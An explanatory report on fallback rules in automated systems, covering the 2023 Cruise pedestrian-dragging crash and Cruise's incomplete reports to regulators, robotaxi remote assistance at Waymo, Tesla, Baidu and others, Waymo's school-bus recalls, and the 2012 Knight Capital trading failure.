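Woodall (2018) reported in *Uber reaches settlement with family of autonomous vehicle victim* that Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber within two weeks of her death. Neither side disclosed the terms.

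Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test. She was crossing a public road and had no way of knowing that the approaching car was experimental or that its makers had restricted its emergency braking. She broke Arizona law by crossing where she did, but that was not consent. William Wallace of the consumer advocacy group Consumers Union (2018) said that Uber's system was "far too dangerous to be tested off a closed track".

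No public authority had assessed the risk on her behalf either. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test automated cars with someone inside, so Uber had never submitted a safety plan to the state. In *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019), his testimony to a US Senate committee, NTSB chairman Sumwalt counted 21 states with no rules for such tests. Arizona had not changed its requirements by then, and other companies could still test there as Uber had.

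## Cruise, 2023: the fallback manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

Uber's test car in Tempe had a safety driver who was supposed to take over when the software failed. Five years later, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was selling rides in San Francisco in cars without drivers. After a collision, a fallback rule determined whether the car stayed in place or moved out of traffic. On the night of 2 October 2023, that rule made a car move while a woman was trapped underneath it.

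The woman was crossing Fifth Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car had no passengers.

The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise. The timings below come from the redacted version of its report, which Cruise (2024) published along with an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

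| Seconds from impact | Cruise car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | 24 km/h | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman point to a possible collision |
| −2.9 | 28 km/h | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | 28 km/h | The software's tracking of her becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | 30 km/h | She lands in the car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 31 km/h | The software starts to brake and steer right |
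| 0 | 30 km/h | The front bumper hits her, and the software registers a side collision |
| 0.23 | | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Up to 12 km/h | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | Up to 12 km/h | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest about 6 metres (20 feet) farther on |

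The woman was critically injured, according to Krisher (2023), in *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by starting to brake the moment she landed in its lane, and concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) also examines what the car did earlier. While she was still walking through the Cruise car's lane, the car more than doubled its speed because its learned prediction software forecast that she would be clear in time. The software later predicted that her path and the Nissan's would cross, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. Slowing down then would have left plenty of room to stop. However, a car that braked whenever two predicted paths crossed in the next lane would brake very often, so this part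 of the crash is harder to blame on the design than what followed.

### How the rule chose between staying and moving

Cruise redacted the full table of responses. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) and the rest of Exponent's analysis still show roughly how the rule worked:

1. Detect a collision. The software combines signals from several sensors and registers a possible collision when they exceed a threshold.
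2. Identify what the car hit. There are two categories, one for vehicles and other large objects and one for people and other small objects. Anything the software can't identify counts as a person.
3. Locate the impact at the front, rear, left or right. The software does this by looking up where it was tracking objects just before contact.
4. Estimate how likely the collision is to have injured someone.
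5. Choose a response. A frontal collision with a person calls for an emergency stop, after which the car stays put. A side collision with a person ranks as less severe, and the car heads for the outermost lane.
6. If the response is to pull over, check whether the car is already in an acceptable place. If it isn't, drive on for up to 100 feet (30 metres) or one full block.

The distinction between front and side impacts makes some sense, because someone hit by the bumper may end up under the car, while someone brushed by its side is more likely to be lying next to it.

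The rule failed at the third step. The woman was lying so close to the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. The tracking data therefore placed her at the car's side, and the software made the car pull over.

A second error was in Cruise's map. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, as the rule required, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software treated the position as unacceptable and drove on. With a correct map, the car might have stayed put despite the first error.

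Cruise's engineers had designed the rule to treat unidentified objects as people, so Exponent found that it made no difference that the software had lost its classification of the woman as a pedestrian. The rule doesn't seem to have had a similar precaution for when the point of impact was uncertain. If it had defaulted to a frontal impact whenever the tracking was unreliable, the car would have stayed where it was.

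### Other signs that someone was under the car

The car had other evidence. One camera had recorded the Nissan hitting the woman. Another showed her feet and lower legs from the moment of impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over her, and the traction control activated while the car dragged her.

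The last two signals came within seconds of a pedestrian disappearing from the tracking data right after another car had hit her a few metres away. A pothole or a slippery patch could explain either signal on its own, but Koopman argues that the software should have allowed for her still being close by. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not have driven on without investigating.

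The car stopped dragging the woman because of another misdiagnosis. Its left rear wheel was spinning against her leg, so it turned at a different speed from the other wheels. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car's software flagged this as a failed wheel-speed sensor. That put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state, which made it stop. Without this error, it might have dragged her up to five times as far.

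Even then, the car took three seconds to stop. Hard braking from 12 km/h, its top speed during the manoeuvre, takes less than one. Cruise had five degraded states, ranked by how well the car could still drive. In the mildest, the car finished its shift. In the third, it pulled over at the side of the road, and in the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane. The ranking was based only on the car's condition, which is sensible for equipment faults, but Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to this crash.

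### The limits of a minimal risk condition

Cruise described the manoeuvre as an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the engineering standard that defines the term requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and despite the name, the remaining risk doesn't have to be minimal in any objective sense. Moving out of traffic lowers the chance that another vehicle will hit the car, but it doesn't protect a person underneath, and the move itself can be the most dangerous part.

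The fallback also used the same tracking data as the main driving software. When the woman landed in front of the car, the driving software tracked her inaccurately and braked late. A second later, the fallback used the same inaccurate track to work out where the impact had been. This was a common-cause failure of the kind Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent by giving their Simplex monitor its own obstacle detector.

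The problem is worse for a rule that applies only after collisions, because it has to work with some of the poorest data the car produces. After a collision, people and objects are very close to the car, often below the view of its sensors, and moving in ways that the prediction software has rarely encountered.

Koopman proposes a stricter rule, under which the car stays still until the system has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath. Staying still requires much less information than moving. It isn't harmless, since one of the tyres came to rest on the woman's leg, but it gives rescuers a chance to act. The rescuers at the scene asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her.

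### The case for pulling over

A car that stops in a traffic lane is a hazard too. Another driver may run into it, and it can block an ambulance or a fire engine. Cruise's cars had repeatedly obstructed traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco, and in August 2023 a line of them had stopped in the North Beach district. Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly after a collision, though he has no direct evidence.

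A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates when moving is the better choice. Suppose that dragging a person and being hit from behind are equally harmful, and that a car waiting 30 seconds on a city street has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious rear-end collision. Moving at once is then safer only if the chance that someone is under the car is below one in 10,000. The chance is far higher than that when the car has just hit something it presumes to be a person. On a motorway at night, the chance of a rear-end collision might be one in 100, and after a scrape with another car there is probably nobody on the ground, so pulling over is likely to be right. This comparison suggests that a designer should treat the two situations differently.

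In San Francisco, there was almost nothing to gain from pulling over, because the speed limit was 40 km/h and the car was already in the outermost lane. A former self-driving executive whom Luu quotes called pullover manoeuvres "magic pixie dust" that companies rely on to make their cars safe. That criticism is too harsh when a car breaks down on a fast road, but it fits a rule that let a car which had just run someone over set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

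Koopman would have the car wait briefly for remote assistance, where a person elsewhere advises the vehicle but doesn't steer or brake it. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one of them had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard bumps. But Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the team saw that evening, so it isn't certain that a short wait would have been enough. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise did.

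Koopman also thinks Cruise removed its in-car safety drivers too early. Even a driver who wasn't watching the road, as in the Tempe crash, would probably have felt the car run over something and kept the car from moving again.

### The recall and Cruise's estimate

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided the data didn't justify it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept carrying passengers under the same rule for three more weeks, until California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere else.

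In November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless vehicles. The remedy was an update to the collision-detection software, which Cruise said would have kept the car still on 2 October. The filing gives no figure for how often the new version would leave a car standing in traffic when it could safely have moved. Such unnecessary stops are the downside of a more cautious rule, so an outsider can't judge how good the new balance is without that figure.

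To estimate how often the problem might recur, Cruise searched its past driving data and simulated similar situations. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Simulation could evidently reproduce the problem once the engineers knew what to look for, but an event this rare is very hard to discover by test driving.

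The range is wide, and the crash is some evidence, though not conclusive, for the more frequent end. Cruise said it had driven just over five million miles by then. If such collisions happen once every 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in five million is about 39%. If they happen once every 100 million miles, it is about 5%.

Whether either rate counts as extremely rare depends on fleet size. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years. Cruise was planning to expand to other cities, which would have shortened both periods. Pedestrians were the most exposed, and they had no way of knowing what the cars would do after hitting someone.

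### What Cruise left out of its reports

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging. That day, the company briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Cruise's staff tried to play a 45-second video that showed the whole crash, but the connection kept failing, and they didn't mention the dragging. According to Luu's notes, a Cruise lawyer wrote afterwards that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian". Only the city's police, fire and transport officials, who saw the video without interruptions, asked about the dragging.

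Cruise's communications staff also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. They were trying to correct early news stories that blamed Cruise's car for the whole crash and left out the Nissan. The correction was fair, but it omitted the dragging, which Cruise's own software had caused.

Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the agency requires companies to describe what happens before, during and after a crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 records this omission and notes that Cruise sent the agency the full video on 3 October. Cruise first described the dragging in a written report to NHTSA in early November. Anyone relying on the earlier reports would have concluded that the car braked, hit a person and stopped, and had no reason to question the fallback rule.

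Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and General Motors, found no proof that Cruise's employees had set out to mislead regulators, but it didn't interview any of the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This doesn't strictly contradict the law firm's conclusion, which Cruise summarised as applying to the spoken briefings, whereas the charge was about a written report. Still, the admission makes it hard to blame everything on a bad internet connection.

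Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000 under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms. It also paid NHTSA $1.5 million. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). All three penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were for what Cruise failed to report, not for the manoeuvre.

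The injured woman received an $8 million settlement, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). That is almost four times the combined penalties.

Vogt resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. Koopman thinks Cruise had to stop its robotaxi service mainly because it had failed to disclose the dragging, and less because of the crash. NHTSA closed the federal safety investigation in January 2025 (*ODI Resume*, 2025). By then Cruise had stopped operating, and none of its driving software was in use on public roads.

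## Robotaxis that ask a person for help

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car after it had already hit someone. Normally, remote staff answer questions from driverless cars whose software can't interpret a scene, such as an unusual road closure, with enough confidence. This is called remote assistance. The software stays in control of the car and determines whether to act on the answer.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use these workers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, likened them to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers. Its head of operations, a former naval aviator, points out in *Advice, not control* (2026) that dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's agents deal with a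 car only when it sends a request.

### From question to answer

Waymo's reply to Markey describes roughly this sequence:

1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request.
2. The system assigns the request to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of question.
3. The agent reviews the scene and answers a question or suggests a path.
4. The software compares the advice with current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it.
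5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to finding a way around an obstacle. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. The software keeps driving while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent responds.

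Motional's cars stop, then send a proposed plan that a human agent can approve or replace. In 2022, about 90% of the cars' requests were about unusual stationary objects. That share has fallen to about 6% because the software has become better at changing lanes and steering around obstacles.

A remote agent answers specific questions and doesn't have to watch for hours in case something goes wrong, as Uber's operator in Tempe did. But the software has to detect when it needs help. If it assigns high confidence to a wrong reading of a scene, it sends no request, and nobody at Waymo is watching the car to notice the mistake. Remote assistance is also too slow for emergencies, so Waymo leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car.

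### Tesla's remote driving and its crashes

In remote driving, a person controls the car from another location. Tesla allows this as a last resort to move a stuck robotaxi. In its reply to Markey, the company says that an operator can take control only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and that the software then limits the speed to 10 mph (16 km/h).

The speed limit matters because a remote driver sees a slightly delayed picture, and each command takes time to reach the car. If the delay is 150 milliseconds in each direction, a car travelling at 10 mph moves 1.3 metres between the camera recording a picture and a command based on it taking effect, even if the driver reacts instantly. At 65 mph (105 km/h), it moves almost 9 metres. Tesla did not give Markey its actual delay.

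Two of Tesla's robotaxis crashed in Austin, Texas, under remote control, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxi*. In July 2025, one car would not move forward under its own software, and its safety monitor asked for help. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator took over while the car was stopped and drove straight into a temporary barricade at a construction site. In its account of this crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, Tesla gave the speed as about 9 mph and the damage as a scraped fender and tyre. Neither car had passengers.

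A third crash followed in Houston in May 2026, when an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end road drove it down a grassy slope into a tree stump at 2 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is bound to be true because crash reports don't include interventions that went well. Tesla doesn't publish how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often interventions end in a crash.

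The low speeds kept the damage small, as Tesla intended. Still, all three operators hit stationary objects, and a person standing where the barricade stood could have been hurt. The public also learned about the Austin crashes late, because Tesla had asked regulators to keep its crash descriptions confidential and released them only in May 2026.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. By February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. That is a reassuring sign that Waymo's cars seldom need the tool, but it also means that its first real use will be on a highway open to traffic.

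### Who answers, and what the companies withheld

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles a week. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Only the agents in the US handle collisions and speak to the police.

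The table combines the companies' replies with their later answers to the senator's staff, which appear in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the agent.

| Company | One-way delay | What the vehicle does if it loses contact or gets no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Drives on until it finds a suitable place to pull over |
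| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
| Zoox | Up to 333 ms | Can pull over without help |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Comes to a "safe state" |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Not given |
| Aurora | Not given | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's office treats the variation in delays as a serious risk and cites research finding that a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous. That research is somewhat relevant to Tesla but much less so to companies whose staff only give advice. An agent needs far longer than 300 milliseconds to understand a scene. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds" but doesn't give the worst case, which would be more useful.

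Remote staff at Aurora work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. No federal standard covers the delays, the shifts or the number of cars per agent.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. May Mobility argued that the companies count sessions differently, so the figures could mislead. Waymo called the raw number of requests immaterial because its software resolves most of them alone. Both arguments have some merit, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the car's plan. That figure would have met Waymo's objection, and Waymo withheld it too. Waymo also declined to share its internal rules on staffing and fallbacks, or to describe any crashes or near misses to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional said it had had no such incidents.

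Markey's office wants to know how often the cars ask for help, mainly to judge how autonomous they are. The figure would also help a city estimate whether the agents could cope if many cars needed help at once.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They can do this without help, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human agent that the software had interpreted the junction correctly.

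Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many confirmation requests arrived at once that they formed a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The company did not publish the number of requests, the longest wait or the number of cars that blocked a road, so readers cannot compare the 7,000 successful crossings with the extent of the delays.

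HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. These figures may be unreliable, because HeadTopics is a news aggregator and gets details of another Waymo incident wrong.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. They took only a few seconds of an agent's time when the fleet was small, but they left cars standing in traffic once the fleet was large and a third of the city had lost power. Waymo's remedy is to notify its cars during a regional power cut, so that they cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively. As a result, agents will catch fewer of the software's mistakes at those junctions.

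Soon after the event, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The mobile network might have failed along with the power, or the cars might have rejected the advice they received. The system might also have sorted and assigned requests poorly, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage would on its own. In its account of 23 December, Waymo described a spike in requests and a backlog. This fits the third explanation best, although Waymo didn't say there how the system ordered the requests.

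The order of answering mattered because some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A is blocking car B, answering B first achieves nothing. A system that handles each car separately can't account for this.

### Why average load says little about a city-wide event

Waymo's February 2026 figures were 70 agents and 3,000 cars. If each answer took 30 seconds, a number invented for this example, one agent could answer 120 requests an hour and 70 agents could answer 8,400. That is 2.8 requests an hour per car, or one about every 21 minutes.

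This staffing looks generous. If each car needs help once every two hours on an ordinary day, the fleet sends about 1,500 requests an hour, which keeps an average of 12.5 agents busy. If the cars need help independently of one another, the number of busy agents has a standard deviation of about 3.5. All 70 agents would be busy at once only in a surge about 16 standard deviations above the average, which would practically never happen.

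A power cut breaks the assumption of independence, as the shared mistakes of Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Suppose 1,000 of the cars are in a city that goes dark, each of them sends a request after every six minutes of driving, and each stands still until it gets an answer. The other 2,000 cars carry on as usual. If the wait is w minutes, the requests per minute are:

1,000 / (6 + w) + 2,000 / (120 + w)

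The agents can answer 140 requests a minute. The queue grows until requests arrive at that rate, which happens when w is about 2.1 minutes. The table compares this with other cases.

| Situation | Time driving between requests in the city | Time an agent needs | Wait for an answer | Cars standing still in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 2 hours | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 4 |
| Power cut | 6 minutes | 30 seconds | 2.1 minutes | 260 |
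| Power cut, harder questions | 6 minutes | 60 seconds | 12 minutes | 670 |
| Power cut, half as many questions | 12 minutes | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 40 |

If agents need twice as long to answer each request, the wait becomes almost six times as long. They could easily need that much time, since a scene with police officers directing traffic around stalled cars takes longer to understand than a dark junction. Halving the number of requests removes the queue altogether, so Waymo's remedy could work well even if it eliminated only some of them.

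The illustration leaves out that Waymo's cars often resolve a question while they wait, which reduces the demand on agents, and that not every agent is certified for every type of question, which reduces the number available to answer. Either way, a company can't predict the load during the power cut from the 18% of capacity in use on the ordinary day. It has to estimate how many cars a single event could affect and how often each would ask for help.

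Zoox gave Markey the most specific plan for when its remote staff are overloaded. The company tracks how busy they are and can call in more people, move sessions to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Taking cars off the road early is probably the safest option, but it leaves people without rides, possibly when public transport has stopped too.

What a car does while it waits matters as much as the length of the queue. Smith writes that a car arguably doesn't belong in the industry's category for cars that need no human to take over if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. If every car could move out of traffic before waiting, a backlog would mostly inconvenience passengers.

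### Wuhan: a lost connection stops a fleet

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. The police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. One car's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Other passengers were afraid to leave because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

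The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a more specific cause. The cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback rule that stopped each car where it was. Several drivers rear-ended the stationary cars. One passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road. Neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought effective help, so traffic police had to rescue the passengers.

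If that account is right, the outage was a common-cause failure, in which one fault stopped about 100 cars and cut off the people who could have advised them. Singh reported in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, so most of the fleet seems to have been unaffected. Stopping in the lane may be a tolerable minimal risk condition for one car on a quiet street, but it is much worse when dozens of cars do it on fast roads at once.

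Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan the next day and had not resumed it 100 days later. In June, Chinese officials completed the final draft of a mandatory national standard for automated driving. It requires a car to control itself sensibly, without relying on remote staff, when communication is unreliable or remote assistance fails.

Remote advice also has physical limits, since it can't move a car with a flat battery. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

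### The wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an agent gave a wrong answer to a question from a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January 2026.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, including oncoming drivers on an undivided road like this one. An oncoming Waymo car without passengers was the first vehicle to stop.

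Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a request that read, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the lane to the car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The vehicle behind the Waymo car followed. Nobody was hurt.

The car had behaved correctly until it received help. Without it, the car might have stayed where it was until the bus retracted its arms, a delay of perhaps a minute.

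Waymo and the other companies assured Markey that their software rejects unsafe advice. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this, and the incident does expose a limit of the safeguard. The software can check a suggested path against its own sensors, as it did with the cyclist. It is much harder to check the answer to a factual question, because the software sends such questions when its own reading of the facts is uncertain. To reject the agent's "No", the car would have needed independent evidence on the same point it had referred to the agent.

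Markey's office also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. The agent probably had a US licence, since they worked in Michigan and the staff without US licences are in the Philippines. A transmission delay is also unlikely to explain the error, because the typical delay from Waymo's US centres is 150 milliseconds and several vehicles had already passed the bus while it was signalling. The agent may have misread the image, misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong button, but the NTSB hasn't said which.

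One possible remedy is to treat the two answers differently. The software can safely accept a "yes" at once, because it keeps the car still. A "no" sends the car past a bus that children may be boarding, so the software could require a second agent to agree, or wait until its own cameras no longer detect flashing lights. The second agent might well make the same mistake as the first, because both would see the same image. Extra checks would also take agents' time and leave more cars waiting behind parked buses, which is the problem San Francisco had.

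The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board has not published a probable cause. It expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so a final report is likely in early 2027.

### The school-bus software fix

By then, Waymo had recalled its software over a different school-bus problem. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA found that the car had passed close to students who were getting off, and opened an investigation in October. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, given how many miles the cars were driving.

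Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a conflict between two rules. One made the car wait for a school bus with its signals on, and the other made it avoid obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. Both rules had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. Then a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The new predictions sometimes indicated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, so a car that had correctly stopped drove on too soon.

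So an update to one learned component had made an old hand-written rule dangerous. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that cars were passing buses more often. They installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, and the company filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, in December. Waymo counted 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the Austin school district knew of 20 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars as of 5 December. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of them, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. School Transportation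 News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count reached 24 by mid-January, after the fix and the recall. Students and their parents had no say in whether Waymo tested its remedy around their buses, and the district, which objected for them, had no power to stop the cars.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency says that most of the incidents it counted happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency is keeping the total confidential. A query is not a finding that the fix failed, though it can lead to another recall.

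"A majority" is hard to interpret without the dates and totals. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query came about 50 weeks after that. If incidents had continued at a constant weekly rate, about 85% of them would have come after the fix. A share of 60% would therefore mean that the weekly rate had fallen by almost three-quarters, even though Waymo was driving more miles. But if NHTSA's count ended in January 2026, the same 60% would mean that the fix had very little effect.

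Some of the incidents after the fix may also have had other causes. The fix changed how the software weighs waiting against obstructing a bus, but it could not help when an agent gave the wrong answer. NHTSA intends to determine what caused these later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if a camera records it or someone sees it, and schools were closed for part of the period.

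Waymo's broader safety record is strong. The company told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. NPR reports 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, and notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. These figures cover the cars and their remote staff together, so they can't show how much the staff contribute. They also leave out illegal passes that end without a crash.

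Human drivers pass school buses illegally too. Austin used to record more than 10,000 such violations a year, and on 12 January the five other vehicles that passed the bus were apparently all driven by people. Waymo says it is confident that its cars do better than human drivers. To support the claim, it would need to publish how often its cars encounter a stopped school bus and how often they pass one illegally. So far it has said only that they handle thousands of these encounters a week.

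## Trading halts and stop switches in financial markets

Stock exchanges had fallback rules for automated decisions long before robotaxis carried passengers. In the older cases, programmers wrote most of the trading software by hand instead of training it. These cases still show fallback rules operating with real money, and their records are accurate to the second. The rules depend only on orders and prices, so they apply in the same way to learned controllers.

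A trading firm can install a stop switch that cuts off its own program, and an exchange can halt trading for everyone. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had no adequate stop switch on the morning of 1 August 2012.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a regulatory order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to Knight's router, the software that split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the router's servers. It originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program, so Power Peg could no longer stop by itself, and Knight didn't retest it.

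In July 2012, Knight Capital installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function in Knight's order router, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

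When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

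Knight's staff could have caught the fault before the market opened. From 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to an order. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from.

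Technical staff then looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, so new orders began to activate it there too. The older version was the dangerous one, although undoing the latest change is a sensible first response when software fails after an update. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

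### Why nothing stopped the router

One of Knight's safeguards kept each order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it exempted orders that arrived before the opening to take part in the opening auction, including the 212 orders. The account for unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups had one for some of its strategies.

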